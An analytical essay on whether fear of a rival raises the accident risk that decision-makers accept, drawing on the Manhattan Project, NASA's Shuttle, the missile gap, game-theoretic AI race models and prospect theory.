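# Does Fear of a Rival Raise the Accident Risk That Decision-Makers Accept?

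## The question, its terms and what would count as an answer

Governments and companies that develop dangerous technology sometimes take a step they would otherwise consider too risky, because they believe an adversary is about to take it first. In the autumn of 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of the American atomic bomb project, let Enrico Fermi build the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of a university's football field in the city, because he believed Germany was working towards the same thing. Compton did not ask the university's president because, as he explained in a memoir quoted in UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, the president could only have said no, and "this answer would have been wrong."

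Historians, psychologists and game theorists disagree about whether and how fear of a rival leads decision-makers to accept a higher risk of accidents. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people mean different things by "accepting more risk".

### Terms

Accident risk is the chance and size of unintended harm from one's own technology or programme. It covers a reactor that runs out of control, but not a bomb that destroys the city its crew aimed at. Size matters as much as chance, and people easily overlook it when the chance is small. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) objected to colleagues who had put the chance of a particle collider destroying the Earth below two in a hundred million and called that safe. Kent pointed out that, with everyone then alive at risk, this bound still allows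 an expected death toll of up to 120.

Perceived threat is what a decision-maker believes a rival can and will do, whether or not the belief is true. By 1942 Germany had mostly given up on a bomb, largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The Chicago scientists did not know this. One of them, Alvin Graves, came to work unexpectedly one morning because he could not sleep and felt that the Nazis were pushing ahead. His belief is enough to explain why he came in, but judging whether the project's risks were worth running also requires knowing what the Germans were doing.

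Accepted risk is the accident risk that a decision-maker knows about, or has chosen not to measure, when they go ahead. Risk they chose not to measure has to count, because otherwise they could lower their accepted risk by cancelling the study that would measure it.

### A rule for going ahead

Suppose a decision-maker can either go ahead or hold back. Let *p* be the chance that going ahead causes an accident and *A* the harm the accident would do. Let *L* be the loss if the rival prevails, on the same scale as *A*, and *d* the amount by which going ahead cuts the rival's chance of prevailing. Leave every other benefit of the technology aside. Going ahead then adds an expected harm of *pA* and removes an expected loss of *dL*, so it is worth doing as long as *pA* is smaller than *dL*. The highest accident probability at which the decision-maker would still go ahead, the risk threshold, is

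$$p^* = \frac{dL}{A}$$

Suppose losing to the rival is twice as bad as the accident (*L* = 100, *A* = 50) and going ahead cuts the rival's chance of winning by ten percentage points (*d* = 0.1). The threshold is then 0.1 × 100 / 50, or 20%. If going ahead cuts the rival's chance by only two points (*d* = 0.02), the threshold drops to 4%, although the rival is just as frightening. If *d* stays at 0.1 but the accident is much worse (*A* = 1,000), the threshold is 1%.

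The rival's overall chance of winning appears nowhere in the formula. A rival who will almost certainly win whatever one does gives little reason to run a risk, and neither does one who has quietly stopped competing, because in both cases *d* is close to zero. So "the enemy is ahead" is not yet an argument for accepting more accident risk. The argument also needs some reason to think that this step, taken now, changes who wins. (The formula treats *d* as fixed; formal models of races let the rival speed up in response.)

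Medicine has used a rule of this sort for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. When testing is not an option, the threshold is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. If the benefit is four times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 20%. The doctor's threshold is a minimum probability of disease, whereas *p*\* is a maximum probability of an accident, but both come from weighing benefit against harm.

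Clinicians often depart from the calculated threshold for treatment, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note in *The threshold model revisited* that the gap can look implausibly large. One explanation is that people do not weigh expected outcomes as the theory requires. Another is that the original model ignored how much a particular patient minds each kind of harm. In their revised version, a patient who gives the harms of treatment double weight should accept treatment only when the probability of disease is twice as high.

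The same ambiguity affects every historical case. When a leader goes ahead at an accident risk that looks far too high, an observer cannot tell from the decision alone whether the leader misjudged something or held a different view of how bad it would be to lose.

### Three changes that look alike

When people say that a threatened government "accepted more risk", they may mean that its threshold rose, so that the decision-maker sees the same danger as before but is now willing to accept it. Compton's explanation of why he bypassed the university president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, fits this description. Compton weighed a reactor accident against a German bomb, whereas Hutchins would have weighed it against the welfare of the university. Because Compton's *L* was much larger, he could tolerate a larger *p* in the same building.

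Decision-makers may also go ahead because they have lowered their estimate of the probability of an accident, without changing the level of risk they accept. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) describes a contractor's study for NASA's Space Shuttle that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel booster rockets. The study's sponsor at NASA rejected this figure and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". After the Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the probability of a fatal failure ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If everyone at NASA had agreed to accept a risk of no more than 1 in 1,000, the managers would have launched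 and the engineers would have refused because their estimates differed.

Jones attributes the pressure on the Shuttle programme to the need to sell the vehicle to Congress as cheap, frequent transport. No enemy was pressing the programme. A conveniently low risk estimate is therefore not proof of rivalry.

Sometimes nobody estimates the risk of an accident. Early in the Apollo programme, a design team calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely from the Moon. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" if they became public, and the agency stopped assessing risk numerically. This account is one engineer's reading of older sources. The engineer, Jones, draws the strong conclusion that this decision was the ultimate cause of the Shuttle disasters. But Jones also reports that the early calculation, together with the fire that killed three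 astronauts in Apollo 1, made Apollo's engineers obsessive about reliability. The chance of an accident may well have been falling while nobody was measuring it, so a missing estimate is much stronger evidence that an organisation lacks candour than that its rockets are dangerous.

These changes call for different remedies. Independent safety reviewers can correct an estimate that has drifted, or insist that someone produce one, but they can do very little about a leader who believes the estimate and thinks that losing to the rival would be worse.

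### Acceptable compared with what?

The formula compares going ahead with holding back, but real decision-makers usually have more than two options. For this reason, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats acceptable risk as a decision problem. People accept a risk only as part of an option they choose, and whether they should have chosen it depends on their other options.

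With the earlier values of *L* = 100, *A* = 50 and a threshold of 20%, suppose that going ahead today carries a 15% chance of an accident and cuts the rival's chance by ten points. This removes an expected loss of 10 and adds an expected harm of 7.5, for a net gain of 2.5, so it is acceptable by the formula. But testing for a few months first would reduce the accident risk to 2% and still cut the rival's chance by eight points, for a net gain of 8 minus 1, or 7. Going ahead today is therefore the wrong choice, even though it meets the threshold. Pauker and Kassirer's clinical model accounts for the option of testing by including a separate threshold for ordering a test.

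A threat can therefore raise accepted risk without changing anyone's values or estimate of the danger, by making slower options look unavailable. Compton had picked out a site in a forest about 25 miles from Chicago, but a strike meant that its buildings would not be ready until the end of the year. The reactor was built under a football stand in the city instead, and it ran on 2 December. Building there saved about a month.

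It also matters who compares the options. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1984) examined three approaches: professional judgement, formal analysis, and bootstrapping, which means inferring acceptable levels of risk from those society has already tolerated. Kent complained that, in practice, whichever scientists a laboratory's managers happen to consult have used their personal criteria to decide whether the largest risks in physics are acceptable. Compton consulted even less widely than those managers.

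### Why the evidence is hard to read

Fear of a rival is seldom the only influence on a decision. In Chicago, Compton feared Germany, but he had also predicted a chain reaction by 1 January 1943 and had that deadline to meet. The technology was untried. The reactor was twenty times larger than any earlier test pile, and its builders worked without blueprints. The strike had ruled out the forest site. The work was also secret, so fewer people were in a position to object. The committee of scientists overseeing the project and its military head, General Leslie Groves, had not known where Compton was building, and finding out caused what Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls "a brief scare".

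Any of these could explain a good part of the decision, and so could confidence in the physics. Compton had checked Fermi's calculation that the reaction would take minutes to double in power, which left time to stop it. He still knew what was at stake if the calculation was wrong. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, cites the historian Richard Rhodes's description of the gamble as "a small Chernobyl". We can't tell from Compton's account whether he would have waited for the forest site if he had faced the same date and strike but no German rival.

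The effect of fear is especially hard to separate from the effect of secrecy, because secrecy can also sustain fear. In the late 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was opening up a large lead in intercontinental missiles, the so-called missile gap. No such gap existed. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), dissenting views, including those of the Army and Navy, were pushed aside, and the true state of Soviet forces stayed secret for years. That secrecy helped keep people afraid.

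The record is full of gambles that failed, because accidents bring commissions of inquiry and inquiries produce documents. Gambles that succeeded leave much less evidence. A programme that runs a 1 in 100 risk of disaster on every launch still has a better than three-in-four chance of getting through 25 launches without one, and it looks prudent throughout. Feynman found that people at NASA often argued that a risk was safe because it had been flown before without failure. According to Jones, Apollo's success similarly seemed to show that the early risk figures had been too pessimistic. A fair test has to choose its cases by the decision, regardless of the outcome, so it must include dangerous choices that ended well and occasions when someone looked at the odds and stopped.

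Finally, leaders explain their decisions afterwards, and the best-known number in this subject comes from one such account. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton recalled the worry that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air or the oceans. Buck quotes him as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She reports that he would have stopped the project if the calculated odds of that had been above roughly three in a million, and that they were slightly below.

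This looks like ideal evidence because it has a rival, a possible accident and an explicit threshold from the man in charge. By the formula, if the project cut Germany's chance of victory by ten percentage points, Compton's limit of three in a million implies that he thought the end of mankind about 33,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory.

The three-in-a-million figure seems to have had no calculation behind it. Kent found no risk estimate in the wartime physicists' analysis, nor anything from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe had long maintained that ignition was impossible; Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, records him saying that his one worry at the first bomb test was that the device would fizzle. Kent nonetheless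 thinks that Compton, who never corrected the interview, probably did regard three in a million as about the limit of what the war justified. Kent may be right, but the figure would then be evidence of Compton's values in 1959 and only slight evidence of what he weighed in 1942.

### What would count as an answer

Good evidence compares the same kind of decision under more and less threat. The best case would be a single programme in which news about the rival changed while the people, technology, deadline and secrecy stayed the same. Comparing two programmes that faced different rivals at the same time gives weaker evidence, because the programmes will also differ in other ways. Experimenters can assign the threat at random, but they have to ask volunteers to imagine stakes that they do not really face. In all of these cases, records from before the outcome are much better evidence than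 memoirs. A written risk limit or estimate is the most useful record, because it can show whether decision-makers changed the level of risk they would accept or their estimate of the risk.

Four views are on offer:

- Accepting more accident risk under threat is a reasoned trade, because losing to a dangerous rival is itself a harm worth taking risks to avoid.
- Threat changes people's judgement, so that they see less danger in their own technology, or look for it less hard, than they would in calmer times.
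- Deadlines, budgets and secrecy do most of the work, and the rival mostly supplies the justification.
- A dangerous rival makes people more careful, because an accident in the middle of a confrontation could start a war.

These explanations predict different things when the threat eases. If the risk is a reasoned trade, people who learn that the rival has dropped out should become more cautious, even if the deadline stays the same. If threat distorts judgement, their estimates of the accident risk should rise, although the technology hasn't changed. If other pressures matter most, very little should change until the schedule or the budget does. If rivals make people careful, safeguards should loosen as the danger passes. The formula also allows for this last possibility. Where a frightened enemy might mistake an accident for an attack, *A* grows with the threat, and the threshold can fall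 just when the rival looks most dangerous.

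## The view that a feared rival justifies more accident risk

People who defend risky steps under threat usually argue first that holding back is also risky. A government that refuses a dangerous technology while its enemy pursues it trades some chance of an accident for some chance of defeat. The US Atomic Energy Commission defended nuclear testing this way in the 1950s, and the Pentagon made a similar case about AI in a 2026 memorandum. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which describes the argument to rebut it, traces it to the old idea in international relations that a clearly stronger state seldom has to fight, because weaker states would be foolish to attack it. If so, a country that delays a technology for safety leaves itself more exposed to its enemies.

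A second argument for the view, which its critics tend to overlook, is that some accidents cross borders, so a country that holds back may still suffer from its rival's accident. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point to the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, whose virus seems likely to have come from a research laboratory. When harm can spread this way, a country that abstains leaves its rival to decide how careful to be. If the rival is careless, developing the technology first might even lower the total risk.

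On this view, decision-makers who are calm and judge the danger accurately can still be right to accept a higher risk of an accident. Game theorists have tried to calculate how much risk is justified.

### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model also fits any other technology with a large reward for arriving first. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

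Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, whoever causes it. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to the team, where *e* is enmity. This ranges from *e* = 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to *e* = 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

These payoffs can quantify the claim that holding back is risky too. Suppose a team has enmity of 0.5 and will win only if it cuts corners. If the rival is perfectly safe, losing is worth 0.5, so the team should prefer to win at any disaster risk below 50%. If the rival is running a 20% risk of disaster, losing is worth only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the team should accept a risk of up to 60%. The rival's carelessness therefore raises the risk the team should accept, and the rival can reason in the same way.

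Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. (Lead and safety share a scale, on which complete safety costs one unit of capability.) If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *D*. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *D*, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The trailing team will undercut the leader if

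$$s - D > (1-e)s, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s > \frac{D}{e}$$

The leader can't be safer than *D*/*e* without being overtaken, and it gains nothing by being less safe. So it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more, which is the result Armstrong and his colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.8 and the disaster risk is 20%. With the same lead and enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk is 60%. At enmity of 0.4 or less, the leader chooses to be completely safe. These cases differ only in how much each team minds losing, not in the technology or the teams' abilities.

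The model supports the view, because one team's extra caution can make everyone less safe. If the leader in the 20% case chose a slightly higher safety level of 0.85, the trailing team would overtake it at a safety level just under 0.45, and the disaster risk would rise from 20% to more than 55%.

But both teams could do better. In the 20% case, the outcome is worth 0.8 to the leader and 0.4 to the trailing team. If both had been bound to full safety, the leader would still have won, and the outcome would have been worth 1 and 0.5. Each team has chosen sensibly and each has lost a fifth of what it could have had. A defender of the view can accept this, because the claim was only ever that a party that cannot bind its rival shouldn't act as if it could. A lot then depends on whether binding the rival is really impossible. (At enmity of 1, the trailing team gets nothing either way and has no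 reason to sign.)

Another option is to make losing less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give away part of the prize. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the disaster risk is 50% without a pledge. If every team pledges half the prize to causes they regard as 40% as bad as a disaster, the paper's formula lowers effective enmity to 0.5 and the disaster risk to 20%. This seems workable for companies competing over profits, but it is harder to see what a state would pledge if the prize were a war-winning weapon.

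The model does not distinguish between the two kinds of prize. Enmity (*e*) measures how bad it is to lose, whatever the reason, so a company that would miss out on a fortune and a government that expects to be conquered can have the same *e*. A race model can therefore show that rivalry raises the accident risk competitors accept without showing that fear of an enemy does.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

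Armstrong and his colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. For two teams, their formulas give these disaster risks:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
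| High enmity, skill matters (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than when they know more. A team without this information can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only add danger to a race it was already winning. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, the winner cuts corners whenever another team is close behind, which happens less often when capabilities are more widely spread. Better intelligence about a rival can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it shows.

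More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. At enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the disaster risk from 56% to 72%. At *μ* = 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak and therefore reckless.

### Where later models disagree

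The original model makes the strong assumption that the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu and his colleagues added luck. In their version a better score only improves the odds of winning, and a parameter they call decisiveness determines by how much. When decisiveness is very high, they recover the *D*/*e* rule. As it falls towards zero, neither state will take any risk, because cutting corners no longer changes who wins. The threshold formula in the previous section behaves the same way. Emery-Xu and his colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high, which considerably narrows the earlier warning about too much information.

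Each state also chooses less safety if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, since it would be making sacrifices for protection that the other side can undo. Safety can drop by half when neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, both contribute equally to the danger, and enmity is 1.

Under the *D*/*e* rule, a smaller lead always means more danger. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the opposite result in some cases, because states can wait. Two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has drawn level has a decent chance of winning without acting recklessly. The danger comes from a capable state that is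 somewhat behind and hates its rival, because it can win only by taking risks with safety. That danger falls if the state catches up.

A little behavioural evidence supports the worry about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also based their choices on what their opponent had just done. This shows that people respond to position roughly as in the models, but not that they are right to do so. The stakes in the experiment were also much lower than in a war.

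Stafford and his colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys the most powerful version before mastering it, provided that deploying it carries a disaster risk above about 20%. If the risk is below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% therefore removes the reason for restraint and raises the overall chance of disaster. Further safety improvements then reduce it.

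Two 2026 models of companies address the claim that the rival will go ahead regardless. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from remarks at Davos in January 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic each said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In the model, two firms keep advancing a technology until they stop for good. Advancing the frontier creates the danger, so the danger ends once both have stopped. While the danger is low compared with the profits from advancing, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if, and only if, the other stops.

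If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they do stop in time. At a certain level of danger, a firm racing alone would rather stop than continue, so whichever firm stops first can count on the other to follow. Armstrong and his colleagues' model has no equivalent, because its teams choose their level of safety only once and never see a rival hold back.

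The good result needs both quick news and trust. If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay, both firms may race until disaster. If news is delayed and each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. But the amount of trust required can be surprisingly small. In the paper's illustrative numbers, which assume a severe danger, a firm that knows its stop will be seen at once should stop first even if it puts the chance of its rival following at only one in twenty. The alternative is a race that will almost certainly destroy both of them. (Faster news isn't always better. At middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.)

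Much also depends on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where the danger persists after firms stop, at a level set by how far the technology has advanced. In that case, raising the danger by the same amount at every level of technology prolongs the race, because firms that already face a serious chance of ruin have less to lose.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three AI labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months,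 with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much an extra month must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a cut of 8.3 points. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 of these points, and another 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5.

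These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The contest's large role therefore results largely from how fast the labs were assumed to race. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%, averaged over the order in which the causes are removed.

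In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Restraint by one lab therefore helps, but catastrophe remains more likely than not, and the lab that holds back gives up most of its chance at the prize. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, which are the ones that worry people who hold this view.

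### Do the premises hold?

The argument for accepting more risk depends on the rival being close, and a leader that misjudges the gap can take far more risk than it needs to. If the earlier team with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5 wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.2, it will choose safety of 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster, when a 20% risk would have been enough to win.

The missile gap was an error of this kind. According to Emery-Xu and his colleagues, the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, but by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. They present this as a case of a state taking risks because it thought it was behind, though their evidence is mostly about how many missiles the Americans built, not how dangerously they built them. They also quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he "would have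 done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

Defenders can fairly reply that Einstein didn't know, and that nobody could have told him in time. The arithmetic partly supports them. If there is a 30% chance that the rival is close enough for a step to matter, the justified risk threshold is about 30% of what it would be if the threat were certain, and that may still be high. But by the same reasoning, defenders must lower the threshold as the evidence of a threat weakens. For AI, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, American leaders who cite a Chinese race to superintelligence should lower their risk threshold substantially.

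For fear of a rival to justify more accident risk, going ahead must also reduce the rival's chances of winning. In Gan's contest, a lab that is level with two others has a one in three chance of winning. A month's head start raises this to about 35%, and a year's to 55%. These odds are assumptions, but they show how little a small lead might be worth. If an accident would be a disaster for everyone and enmity is no greater than 1, the threshold formula implies that the added accident risk anyone accepts should not exceed the increase in their chance of winning (leaving aside accidents the rival might cause). A month's lead would then justify less than 2 percentage points of added risk, and a year's lead about 22.

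Some people who favour speed want a lead so that they can use it later to work on safety. The *D*/*e* rule seems to support them, since bigger leads go with more safety. But teams in that model are given their leads, whereas real teams have to earn them, perhaps by skipping precautions, and then keep them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They point out that perfect security is impossible and that the lead meant to leave time for safety would not exist. If a rival can steal the work, a country could take the risks of racing and still gain no lead.

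The kind of accident matters at least as much as the rival. Accepting more accident risk to beat a rival is easiest to defend when an accident would be local and defeat would be total, as Compton believed when he weighed a reactor failure in Chicago against a German bomb. It is hardest to defend when the accident would be worse than losing. The highest risk of ending mankind that Compton would reportedly accept, combined with the earlier assumption about how much the bomb project helped, implies that a Nazi victory would be about 1/33,000 as bad as the end of mankind. If that fraction is his enmity, then under the *D*/*e* rule even a minuscule lead is enough for complete safety. Someone with those values could consistently risk a reactor failure in a city but refuse to risk igniting the atmosphere, while fearing the same enemy equally.

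Rendall and his colleagues put losing control of superintelligence in the worse category, because it could threaten human survival whichever country built the system. Armstrong and his colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would rather have the disaster than see its rival win. Some people may hold that preference, but they would have to defend it openly. They could not defend it on grounds of national security, because the disaster would destroy their own nation too.

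The defenders' best reply is again that the rival's accident would be just as deadly, so the more careful side should get there first. This has some force, since in the example with a 20% disaster risk, the trailing team could have won only by running a risk of more than 60%. But the reply works only while the side using it is more careful than its rival, and racing pressures that side to take less care. A government that relaxes its safety rules to win weakens its reason for thinking that it should be the one to win.

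Finally, the argument assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on one's own. If it does, going ahead creates some of the threat it is meant to answer. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and his colleagues, he hoped the Americans would feel hopelessly behind and give up. Instead, the Americans built more than a thousand missiles by 1965. Rendall and his colleagues fear a similar effect in AI, where an American race to superintelligence could provoke the Chinese effort it is supposed to beat. They also worry that a state might attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, or that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, might lead to war. They think a deliberate attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme is hard to imagine for now, but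 would become more likely if that rival's systems were visibly improving themselves.

A country that believes its rival is mainly reacting to it has options that the simple argument for accepting more risk leaves out. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, though when the rewards of coming first are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. If the rival is racing for its own reasons, unilateral restraint will do much less to slow it, and the case for accepting more accident risk is strongest. To tell which kind of rival it faces, a government has to check whether the rival's pace changed after its own did. A government that has never slowed down lacks evidence of how its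 rival would respond to restraint.

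## The view that threat changes how people judge accident risk

The case for accepting more accident risk under threat depends on decision-makers judging that risk accurately and weighing it sensibly against the danger of losing. Some psychologists doubt that people do this well when they feel threatened. On their view, a threatened leader may take a risk that the same leader would refuse when calmer, even with the same values and information.

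Threat could lead decision-makers to accept more accident risk by making them more eager to gamble, by changing how likely they think an accident is, or by making them stop looking for problems. Psychologists have mostly studied these possibilities separately, using risks that have little to do with dangerous technology.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance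 that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. As a rough illustration, suppose that people feel a gain or loss in proportion to its square root. Saving 200 people then feels like 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 feels like 8.2, so the certain option is better. But losing 400 people feels like 20, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 feels like only 16.3, so the gamble hurts less. (In the full theory, losses also count for more than equal gains, and people give small probabilities too much weight.)

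The same arithmetic can move a risk threshold even when the facts and stakes stay the same. Suppose that holding back means a certain loss of 10 and an accident would mean a loss of 50. Someone who weighs expected losses should go ahead at any accident probability below 20%. If they weigh the square roots of the losses instead, the threshold rises to 45%. If they also take the aftermath of an accident as the reference point, holding back looks like a gain of 40 and going ahead safely like a gain of 50, and the threshold drops to 11%.

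But the gamble is attractive only because the loss from holding back is certain. If holding back adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing 100, the expected loss is still 10, but the square-root threshold is only 14%. Tversky and Kahneman found this pattern in people's answers. Most respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75, but most also preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100.

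Prospect theory predicts that frightened leaders will gamble if they think they are already losing and will certainly go on losing unless they act. A leader who thinks defeat is merely possible may instead be more cautious than the expected losses warrant.

### Prospect theory and political leaders

Political scientists took up prospect theory because it seemed to explain why usually cautious governments sometimes take large risks. Jack Levy, one of the first to do so, argued that states get used to gains faster than to losses. When one state takes territory from another, the winner soon regards it as its own, while the loser still wants it back. Both then think they are avoiding a loss, so both may gamble. Something similar could happen when one country overtakes another in a technology.

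Rose McDermott applied prospect theory to President Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980. She argues that Carter chose a risky mission because he had already lost a great deal, at home and abroad, and waiting meant accepting those losses. The mission was called off after several helicopters failed, and eight servicemen died when a helicopter hit a transport aircraft as the rescue force was leaving.

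Taliaferro (2004) makes the most general claim in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk*, arguing that great powers intervene in distant regions that pose no direct threat to their territory because their leaders hate to lose power, status or prestige. He adds that they often persist as losses mount, and may even take risks against other great powers to rescue a failing intervention. *Balancing risks* (2004) applies the argument to Germany in the Morocco crisis of 1905, Japan's decisions for war in 1940–41 and the United States in Korea in 1950–51.

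These studies are mostly about the risk of war or military failure. The risk that led to the eight deaths in Iran counts as accident risk in the sense used here, but most of the others do not. Someone who will gamble on a war may also gamble on an untested reactor, but that is an extrapolation.

A more serious objection is that historians can choose the reference point after they know what happened. Compton went ahead in Chicago, so a historian can say that his reference point was a world without a German bomb and that he was trying to avoid losing it. If he had waited for the forest site, a historian could say that his reference point was America's existing position and that he was protecting it. Because the theory can explain either choice, it doesn't explain much. The review *Prospect Theory in International Relations* quotes Levy's concession that attempts to test the theory on world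 politics "faced serious conceptual and methodological problems".

The best reply is that historians can often establish the reference point from evidence other than the decision, such as what leaders had earlier said they were entitled to. Winger (2017), in *Prospect Theory and Civil–Military Conflict*, uses people's jobs as evidence. Winger argues that after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the demilitarised zone between the Koreas in 1976, civilian and military leaders recommended different responses because their different responsibilities gave them different reference points. If a job predicts a reference point, a historian can assign one before looking at what anyone recommended.

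This reply seems right to me in principle, but it leaves a harder problem.

A leader who faces a large loss has reason to accept more risk simply because more is at stake. Showing that the framing made the difference would require two decisions with the same stakes but different descriptions, as in Tversky and Kahneman's problem about 600 lives. Historical records rarely contain such a pair.

### Fear and anger

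A threat can make people afraid, angry or both, and the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that these emotions have opposite effects on how people judge risk. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and made cautious choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and chose riskier options. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's.

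Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference to angry people feeling more certain and more in control. Lerner said in an interview carried by WVXU (2015) that angry people feel that "they themselves will prevail or they will be the exception."

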